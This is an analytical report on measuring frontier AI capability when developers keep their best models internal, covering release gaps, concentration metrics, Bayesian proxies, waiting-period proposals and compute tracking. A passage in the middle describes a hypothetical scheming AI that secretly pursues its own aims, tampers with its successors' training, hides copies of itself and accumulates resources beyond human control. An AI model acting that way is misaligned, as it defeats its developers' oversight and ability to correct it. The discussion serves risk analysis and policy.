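# Measuring frontier AI capability when the strongest systems are used only inside their developers

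## What outsiders want to measure and what has moved out of sight

Frontier capability is what the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, whether or not their developers have released them. A few companies build these systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each system is built around a model, a large neural network that the company trains on text and other data and then adapts to work such as programming and research. Outsiders, such as governments, universities, rivals and ordinary customers, can test a released model by buying access to it, but they can't do this with a model that the company keeps internal.

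As of December 2026, the leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. Anthropic disclosed one as "Model 2" in its August risk report, and Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company did not intend to release it. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November some staff thought their employers' unreleased models were too dangerous to release at all.

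Internal deployment means that a developer uses its own AI system without releasing it to outsiders. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) distinguish this from development, when a system is not yet in operation. An internally deployed system is already doing useful work, such as writing the company's code or analysing its experiments. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation group Apollo Research expected the practice to grow, and thought it likely that companies would use some of their most advanced systems only in-house, possibly for the systems' entire working life.

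The release gap is the difference between a developer's best internal model and its best public one, in time or in measured capability. The boundary is blurred because a release can be partial. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic was using a model named Mythos Preview heavily in-house and offering it to certain customers, but not to the general public. A gap can also exist between two versions of the same model. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them read private code or launch training runs. The public version refuses some requests and has none of those permissions, so testing it can understate what the same model does inside the company.

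### What a release lets outsiders see

Most public knowledge of AI capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Because single benchmarks are narrow and soon become too easy, the research organisation Epoch AI fits one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to the results of many benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

Paid access lets outsiders run those benchmarks themselves and add tasks the developer has never seen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, works partly this way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) draws on METR's tests of public models to judge how much AI can speed up AI research. The post's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so access doesn't guarantee a good measurement, even when a model is publicly available.

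Developers publish research papers and usually release a new model with a system card, a document that reports the tests they ran beforehand. Users, journalists and competitors then find out what the developer missed or left out.

When a company keeps a model internal, outsiders lose some of these sources and the others become less useful. They lose paid access, and with it independent benchmarking and user reports. The company can still publish papers and system cards with scores for a model it does not sell, but it chooses the tests and nobody outside can rerun them. A system card for a public model may also describe a model well short of the frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a wide variety of evaluations and concludes overall, under the company's safety policy, that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

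Outsiders get direct measurements of an internal model's capability only when its developer decides to disclose them. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment generates no outside signals at all, which is too strong, because a company with a secret model still buys chips, draws electricity, hires people and raises money. They also raise a harder problem, that "the best internal model" may not be one fixed thing that anybody could score. Engineers can retrain an internal system and connect it to other systems week by week, with no natural checkpoint, whereas a released model has a name, a version and a date, and customers want it to stay stable.

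Outsiders have been given access to internal models on a few occasions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluator use their most capable ones. METR drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), and found that the companies' agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. The pilot is of little use for judging which company is ahead, though, because any company could withdraw silently and METR tried not to invite comparisons between their capabilities. METR returned to Anthropic alone in the autumn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators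 had found most informative.

Anthropic did give figures for the release gap between its in-house Model 2 and its named models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz's long commentary on the August document, relays that Model 2 scored 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5, the top of the named range, which is about a month of progress. The gap looked much larger on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic did not try to give an in-house model a full set of general skills. The guess is reasonable. Any general index could understate a model built solely to do AI research, because its developer has no reason to make it good at the other things the index counts.

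### Two measures of concentration

Concentration means how unequally capability, or the computing power ("compute") behind it, is divided among developers. It matters because governments and rivals can check a leader or do without it, and can undo a bad arrangement, while several developers are close together. That may stop being true if one developer gains a long lead. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could accumulate enough power to disrupt democratic institutions without being detected. The public needs to know early enough to have a say or to prepare, as METR argued in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

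One way to measure concentration is by the leader's lead in months:

lead in months = 12 × (leader's score − runner-up's score) ÷ points gained per year

Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Both figures depend on which models are included, and they leave out any model that nobody outside its developer can test.

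An invented example shows how much that can matter. Suppose that three developers have the scores below and that the frontier rises by 15 points a year. (The rate is not far-fetched: 1.5 points in a month, the figure for Model 2, would make 18 in a year.)

| Developer | Best public model | Best internal model | Release gap in points | Release gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 165 | 15 | 12 |
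| B | 149 | 152 | 3 | 2.4 |
| C | 148 | 150 | 2 | 1.6 |

On public scores, A leads B by one point, or 0.8 months, so the race among the three looks close. Inside the companies, however, A leads by 13 points, or 10.4 months.

The visible lead is misleading here more because the release gaps are unequal than because they are large. If all three developers held back 15 points, their internal models would score 165, 164 and 163, and the visible lead would equal the real one. The real lead is the visible lead plus the difference between the leader's release gap and the runner-up's, which here is 1 + (15 − 3) = 13 points. Measuring concentration is therefore slightly easier for outsiders than measuring the absolute level of the frontier, since they need only find out whether one developer is holding back much more than the others. They can still get the order wrong. If C had the internal model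 at 165 and A had only 151, A would lead in public but be last internally.

The growth rate in the formula also needs care because it changes over time. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If growth in the example doubles to 30 points a year, A's 13-point lead shrinks from 10.4 months to 5.2, although A's model is still 13 points ahead of B's. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that as progress speeds up, a release delay of the same number of months hides a larger difference in capability. Doubling growth from 15 to 30 points a year raises the difference hidden by a six-month delay from 7.5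 points to 15. A lead measured in months can therefore move in the opposite direction from one measured in points, so it is safer to give both.

If only the leader accelerates, so that A gains 30 points a year while B still gains 15, B would need 10.4 months to reach A's present score of 165. By then A would have reached 191, and the gap would have doubled to 26 points. The formula should therefore use the follower's growth rate, and its result is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position, not the time it needs to catch up.

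The other measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, comes from competition policy. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, three equal firms score about 3,333, and ten equal firms score 1,000. If three developers held 60, 25 and 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, the index would be 3,600 + 625 + 225 = 4,450. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so small firms have little effect on the index.

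The Herfindahl-Hirschman index suits quantities that can be added up and divided into shares, such as chips, training compute or revenue. It does not suit capability scores such as the ECI, which have no natural zero, so a model's share of the total points is meaningless. Treating the scores in the table as shares gives almost the same index for the public models (3,333) and the internal ones (3,339), even though the lead in months grows thirteenfold. For capability, the lead is the better measure. The index is better kept for compute, which outsiders can try to estimate without access to a laboratory.

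### How a proxy carries information

Compute is one example of a proxy: something outsiders can observe that is correlated with capability they cannot observe. Share prices, job advertisements and electricity contracts are others. Correlation alone does not make a proxy informative. What counts is how much likelier the observation is if a given hypothesis is true than if it is false, and Bayes' rule, the basic theorem on updating beliefs, makes this exact:

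odds after the observation = odds before × (probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the hypothesis is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves belief where it was, however striking the observation may seem.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a developer has an internal model a year ahead of its public one. The developer then leases a large new data centre. A company with such a model might do this with a probability of 90%, and a company without one with a probability of 60%, since AI companies are leasing data centres anyway. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 4 and the analyst's estimate rises only to 27%. Now suppose the developer instead publishes a mathematical proof that its public model cannot come near to reproducing. Perhaps 30% of companies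 with a hidden lead would publish such a proof, but only 3% of companies without that lead could. The ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 4 and the estimate rises to 71%.

When a developer has a hidden lead, a lease is much more likely than the other sign (90% against 30%), but it is much weaker evidence of the lead. A developer would lease nothing 10% of the time if it had a hidden lead and 40% of the time if it didn't, so the absence of a lease lowers the analyst's estimate of a hidden lead from 20% to about 6%. Evidence from chips and buildings may therefore be better for ruling out a hidden lead than for revealing one, though that depends on whether a company really needs new buildings to get ahead.

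Two analysts can also agree on every ratio and still reach different conclusions because they started from different probabilities. One who started at 5% would reach only 34% after seeing the proof.

Analysts who combine proxies may multiply the likelihood ratios only if the observations are independent once one knows whether the hypothesis is true. A lease and an electricity contract, each with a ratio of 1.5, would have a combined ratio of 2.25 if they met this condition. But if the contract is for the same building, and anyone who leases the building must sign one, the contract adds no evidence and the combined ratio is still 1.5. The same problem arises when several newspaper stories rely on one employee.

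The probabilities in these examples are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. To learn how often a surge in spending precedes a jump in capability, someone has to observe the jump. So far this has been possible because companies have released models some months after buying chips, and outsiders have tested them. Each unreleased model removes one such check. Analysts would then have to rely on ratios estimated from the years when companies still sold their best models, with less and less reason to think those ratios still held.

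## The view that the strongest systems will pass out of public sight

Some writers expect developers to stop releasing their best models. Stix and colleagues made this case at length in April 2025. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable staff an AI company has, so a model that can do part of their job is worth a great deal to its developer. A company with a better model can also build the next one sooner, while selling the model shows competitors what it can do. Stix and colleagues therefore expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and thought they might then cut back on outside release.

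The evidence was thin at the time. Stix and colleagues cited Google's use of AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, and a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. They admitted that the public knew very little about how companies used their own systems.

They were concerned about two dangers that start from the same loop, in which an AI system helps a company develop a better system, which then becomes the company's new researcher. In one scenario, the company loses control of this loop because one of its systems is a "schemer", which secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to work normally. Since it has access to the company's code and training runs, it can tamper with the training of its successors, hide copies of itself and gather resources until people can no longer stop it.

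In the other scenario, the systems may be perfectly obedient, and the danger comes from whoever commands them. Stix and colleagues describe a company that goes through an internal "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and gains economic and political power to rival a state's. If the company has no internal checks, a small group or one person could use the systems to stage a coup. They write that all this could happen "entirely undetected to outside observers".

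Events since then support the claim about first use better than the claim about detection. Anthropic used its strongest models in-house before the public could, but it also disclosed that Model 2 existed. As Mills reported, one of the company's mathematicians used an unreleased research version of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. So outsiders at least knew that a very strong model existed.

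### Why the gap might widen by default

Patel explains how a company could come to keep its strongest systems in-house without setting out to be secretive. Releasing a model slows down work on the next one, because the developer has to build filters for dangerous requests, design an interface, secure the model on its cloud partners' servers, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model in skills that customers want but its own researchers don't need, such as making animated videos or PowerPoint slides.

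Patel also expects releasing models to become politically riskier. As far as he can tell from the data, AI has not yet automated white-collar jobs from end to end, but he thinks it probably will in a year or two. If each release then puts another group of people out of work, companies may fear that the government or the public will turn on them, a reaction that internal research does not provoke.

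Meanwhile, the relative benefits of release shrink. Patel thinks a company will earn far more in the long run by being first to build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people in almost every field) than by selling slightly more use of its current models.

Patel's conclusion depends mostly on what companies think a head start is worth, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a release would bring in $3 billion, cost $0.5 billion and delay research by two weeks. The release is worthwhile as long as the company values a week of research at less than $1.25 billion. If the company comes to value a week at $2 billion, the same release leaves it $1.5 billion worse off, even though customer demand hasn't changed.

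His evidence is a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness, which he cites in a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026). According to the letter, Anthropic accounts for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. For every unit of customer use, Anthropic's own use therefore rose from at most 0.11 units to about 0.5, more than a fourfold increase. By the letter's estimate, over 70% of Anthropic's compute also goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. This is weaker evidence, because a company that cared only about sales would also have to train models to sell. The rise in Anthropic's own use is stronger evidence, although it doesn't show that its staff are using a better model than its customers are.

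### A waiting period, and compulsory release

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei lists five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A company would have to wait, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to avoid models that build their successors without any human intervention or understanding, while still allowing routine help such as writing code to filter data.

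Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on its own models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that he is nearly lost for words. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, presents the difference between 14 days and 60 as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors.

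The wait would apply to each new model in turn, but the delays would add up slowly because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only a little worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates roughly agree, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so neither does much to confirm the other.

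The waiting period alone would do little to help anyone measure the frontier, because a company could wait 60 days and then use the model internally without ever showing it to outsiders. Patel would also require a model to have been publicly available for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor. A company that wanted to use a model for research soon would then have to release it quickly, which reverses the incentive he is worried about. Outsiders would also have three months to test each model before it was used to build the next.

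However, outsiders might not be testing quite the same model. In Patel's example, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for AI research unless Fable, a related model, had also been released to the public. He also thinks it might be sensible for released models to refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them to catch up during the wait. But outsiders would most want to measure research ability, so somebody would still need access to the unrestricted version.

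The amendment also leaves out every internal use except building successors. Without breaking the rule, a company could keep a model to itself for years, use it for financial trading or political strategy, and so gain the kind of power Stix and colleagues describe.

Enforcing any waiting period requires knowing when a model was created, which is hard to establish if engineers retrain it every week. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer file a hash with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights (the numbers it learned in training). The company could use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, initially ten and possibly rising to 90. The auditor could later check whether a version in use was one on file. But the rule would cover a family of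 models only once one of them was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait, and the developer would be the first to judge that. The scheme would penalise developers who judged wrongly, so somebody else would eventually have to measure the model too.

### Models that are too dangerous to release

If the staff in Mills's story are right about their companies' strongest models, a rule that pushed the companies to put those models on the market could do great harm. A determined user might find a prompt that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, and the monitoring system might miss it.

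Patel replies that a model with such poor safeguards is even less fit to build its successor. He says keeping it for research is like deciding that your pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with your baby. His rule wouldn't force a company to release a dangerous model. The company could take as long as it liked over the safeguards if it kept the model out of research until they were ready. He also argues that a company has to solve all the problems of public release before it can trust a model to build its successor. A monitor that can't catch a model helping to make a weapon can't be relied on to catch one poisoning the next model's training data.

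This is convincing about monitors but less so about misuse. A public model takes instructions from huge numbers of strangers, a few of whom want to cause harm, while an internal one mostly takes them from employees. A model with no hidden aims could still obey a terrorist who found the right prompt. Such a model would be unfit for sale but might be reasonably safe in a laboratory, and Patel's rule would keep it out of research for a reason that has little to do with research. His reply works better for the models that Mills describes, which sources say are difficult or impossible to control even in internal tests. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded the general point to her: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

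AdamYedidia came to support the amendment but still doubts that a trouble-free period of public use would be much evidence that a model is safe to use in research. That doubt seems right, because a model answering customers' questions has few of the opportunities for sabotage that it would have inside its developer's training runs.

According to Mills, some people see a compromise in which the leading companies keep frontier models internal and give outsiders products built on them for business, science or mathematics. Outsiders could test those products, but they would measure only as much of the model's ability as the developer made available.

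### What pushes developers to release or to boast

Research needs chips, and customers help pay for them. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discussed how the two companies can outbid everyone else for compute because they earn more from it. A company that stopped selling its best models would risk losing that advantage. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills expect financial incentives to prevail, and fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

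Investors could replace customers as a source of money for a while. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In the first test, shareholders did not demand new products in return. When Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, the shares rose by roughly 7% at the opening, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading is slight evidence, especially after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The delay also cost the company no immediate sales, whereas withdrawing a finished product would have.

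Rivalry is a stronger reason to release, at least while the race is close. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If one company withholds a model, its customers can soon buy something comparable elsewhere. This pressure weakens as the leader gets further ahead, which is when outsiders would most want to see its model. Rivalry also gives every company a reason to use a new model for research at once.

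Companies compete for staff as well. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A practice can attract only people who have heard of it, so companies competing for staff benefit from publicity, but they can get it without releasing a model. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems, which advertised the company's research without letting anyone else use the model.

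### What would count against each side

Patel thinks the value of a research lead will come to outweigh everything else. The contrary view is that developers will keep needing customers, and will lose them if they hold back their strongest systems. Which view is right depends partly on how soon AI can take over AI research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel could be right even if Erdil's lower figure is correct, because companies act on their own estimates, and even a 20% chance of so large a gain could justify giving up some sales.

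Patel's prediction would look wrong if AI came to do most of a company's research and the company still released its best models within a few months. The case for it would also be weaker if the in-house share of Claude use fell back. The contrary view would be hard to defend if a leading developer used a model internally for a year or more without releasing it, even as customers left for rivals with better public models.

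Anthropic's recent conduct does not fully fit either view. The Straits Times reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models, as Patel would expect, but has also delayed the full internal deployment of one. A company that cared only about its research lead would have delayed the release and gone ahead with the internal use, so caution explains the two delays better. Most outsiders, however, can see only that a model has not been released. They would need someone inside the company, such as an embedded evaluator, to tell them whether its researchers are already using it.

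## The view that chips, buildings and electricity give the frontier away

Outsiders may be able to learn a good deal about a developer's secret models without a source inside the company, because the equipment those models need is hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and the rest to land, construction and utilities. Someone has to make the chips, approve the building, supply the electricity and install the cooling, and most of those people keep records or leave something a satellite can photograph.

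Researchers who design treaties to limit AI rely on the same fact. An article on such treaties in *War on the Rocks*, a defence publication, treats limits on computing resources as the most straightforward to verify, because data centres and their power sources are visible. The chip supply chain is also narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

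The argument works better for estimating the upper limit of a developer's capability than its actual level. If outsiders know roughly how many chips a developer has, they can estimate the largest training run it could have carried out, whether or not it released the result. They can also compare developers, though this doesn't show whether more compute leads to better models.

### Following the chips

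Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their peak speed. For Nvidia, the largest supplier, it divides the AI revenue the company reports each quarter by estimated prices for each type of chip. Nvidia has disclosed that it shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation up to October 2025, so Epoch AI can check its model against those figures. Epoch AI estimates that all makers together had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025.

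Not all of those chips were running by then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one or two quarters between sale and operation. A one-quarter delay leaves about 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, and a two-quarter delay leaves 12 million. The delay also changes over time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it happened "within weeks". Sales of a new generation of chips can also take time to appear in the accounts. Nvidia recently started shipping its Rubin chips, but Epoch AI noted in October 2026 that Nvidia had recognised no sales of them by the end of its July quarter.

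Sales figures reveal little about the buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, then adjusts the result to fit the companies' reported spending. Nvidia also said in its latest annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" had accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from its customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes the company to be OpenAI. The note is a good clue to the user's identity, but Nvidia gave no percentage, so it is little help in estimating how much that user consumes.

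Export licences and customs records help show which countries chips go to. A licence can give early warning, as when the US Commerce Department decided in November 2025 to allow sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, but a licence only permits a sale. Customs entries come later and record goods that crossed a border, though often under a broad product category and in a distributor's name.

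### Finding and sizing the buildings

Searches for data centres usually begin with written sources. Epoch AI learned from a newspaper that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. It then searched satellite images of the county for cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site it had already identified in Indiana.

Building and air-quality permits often give the earliest detailed picture of a data centre, sometimes before construction starts. Data centres keep diesel generators in case the power fails, and in the United States an operator normally needs an air-quality permit for them. The application lists the number and size of the generators, and often the address, the owner and the planned buildings. Total generator capacity is a guide to the site's peak power, but it can be far below the true figure, especially at the largest AI sites,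 which increasingly don't back up everything.

Plans also change, and companies don't always keep to their permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. Other developers hide their names. According to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, Meta has operated behind a holding company called Wildcat LLC, and planned American data centres, unlike power plants, are not listed in a public queue that anyone can download.

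Some utilities publish large requests for power. In May 2025 the Memphis utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts (MW) and had asked for another 150, which the utility expected to supply in the autumn. Outsiders therefore had several months' notice that the site's supply would double, although a request is only an upper limit on what the customer will use.

Satellite images help to establish what a company has actually built. Free images with ten-metre pixels are good enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. In commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, analysts can count the fans on the cooling units, and Epoch AI uses the type, size and number of units to estimate the power of the computers inside:

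computer power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the cooling water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to a capacity of about 212 MW.

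Estimating a data center's power from its visible cooling equipment is imprecise. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of computer power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it puts at 300 MW probably has between about 215 and 420 MW. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger errors. When Epoch AI treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, it estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

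Images are especially useful for checking what companies announce. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site at Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found unfinished foundations in an image from earlier that month, and judged that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

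Ordinary images show much less once the roof is on, but thermal images can help show whether the site is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, and the British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can take them at a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises the images as a way to confirm that a site operates as agreed, though this is a vendor's description of its own product. Heat is evidence that chips are drawing power, but it doesn't show what they are computing.

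Specialists with much the same evidence can still disagree about dates. *Data Centers 2026* points out that Epoch AI lists Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach 1 GW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. Many sites are also in no public database. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its own database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Chip sales are therefore a better guide than buildings to the world total, though buildings are more useful for locating particular large clusters.

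### From a gigawatt to a training run

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, that the chips perform. Suppose analysts find a site with 1 GW of computing equipment. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) once its share of the server and network is included, so the site could hold

1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 714,000 chips.

Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice a training run might achieve 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the site could perform

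714,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Training run, in 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 |
| The 1 GW covers the whole facility, which uses 1.4 watts for every watt of computing | 1.6 |
| The chips are Nvidia GB200s, which need about 0.83 kW per H100e | 3.8 |
| The run uses 8-bit numbers, doubling the speed of each chip | 4.4 |
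| The chips achieve 30% of peak speed | 1.7 |
| The chips achieve 50% of peak speed | 2.8 |
| The run lasts 60 days | 1.5 |
| The run lasts 180 days | 4.4 |
| The run uses a quarter of the site | 0.6 |

Each change looks modest on its own, but the changes multiply. Assuming whole-facility power, with half the site running for 60 days at 30% of peak speed, gives about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Assuming GB200 chips and 8-bit numbers, with the whole site running for 180 days at 50% of peak speed, gives about 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly fifty times as much.

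Outsiders can narrow this range somewhat. They can often infer the chip type from when the site opened and what its owner was buying a few months earlier, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers. Only the developer knows how long the run lasts, how much of the site it uses and what speed it achieves. The upper limit is still useful, because even on the generous assumptions, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would take this site more than two and a half years. A developer could finish sooner only by combining several sites, which outsiders can also try to count.

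The same arithmetic applies to a developer's whole supply of chips. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated in 2026, based on Anthropic's overall compute, that the company had trained Mythos with around 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of it, the whole fleet would need 24 days for such a run and 27% of the fleet would need 90 days, so Greenblatt's figure is quite possible.

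Other assumptions give very different figures. A tenth of the fleet running for 60 days would give 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and half running for 120 days would give 2.5 × 10²⁷. Anthropic's chips come from three makers and sit in several places, so the company may not have been able to use them as one machine. It also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that the final training run comes only after a long series of trial runs, including runs for models that the company never releases. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would also be roughly in line with the long-run trend in training compute, so the estimate can't show whether Anthropic had done something unusual.

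The method has the advantage of not depending on a release. The ceiling for Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 comes from the same chip supply as the ceiling for Mythos. But for the same reason, the method can't distinguish a company that has trained a much stronger secret model from one that has used the same compute on failed experiments.

### Who has how much

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is the latest public comparison of leading developers. It gives the total compute each used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX.

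| Developer | Median estimate, millions of H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own disclosure of electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, and a judgement of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A leaked OpenAI memo, and Amazon's data centres |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, and a judgement of the laboratory's share |
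| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its data centres in Memphis |

Epoch AI produces these ranges by simulation. It gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values, draws from all of them at random many times, and reports the middle 90% of the results. It acknowledges in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that setting the inputs involves some guesswork, so the reliability of a 90% range depends on the judgements behind them.

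The OpenAI figure is the most solid of the large ones. The company disclosed that it had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that each year's additions matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, and allowed a 10% chance that OpenAI meant the power of whole facilities rather than of computers alone. It checked its estimate against one based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025, which gave a similar result of 1.64 million H100e. For 2024, the same check gave 506,000 H100e, compared with 384,000 from the power figures, so the close match for 2025 may be partly luck.

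Anthropic's figure comes from a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. OpenAI had a reason to make a competitor look small, so Epoch AI widened the range. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, lower than the capacity estimate would suggest. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it because many of its chips are Amazon's and Google's own designs. Amazon's Indiana campus offers some independent support for the estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was probably its sole or main user.

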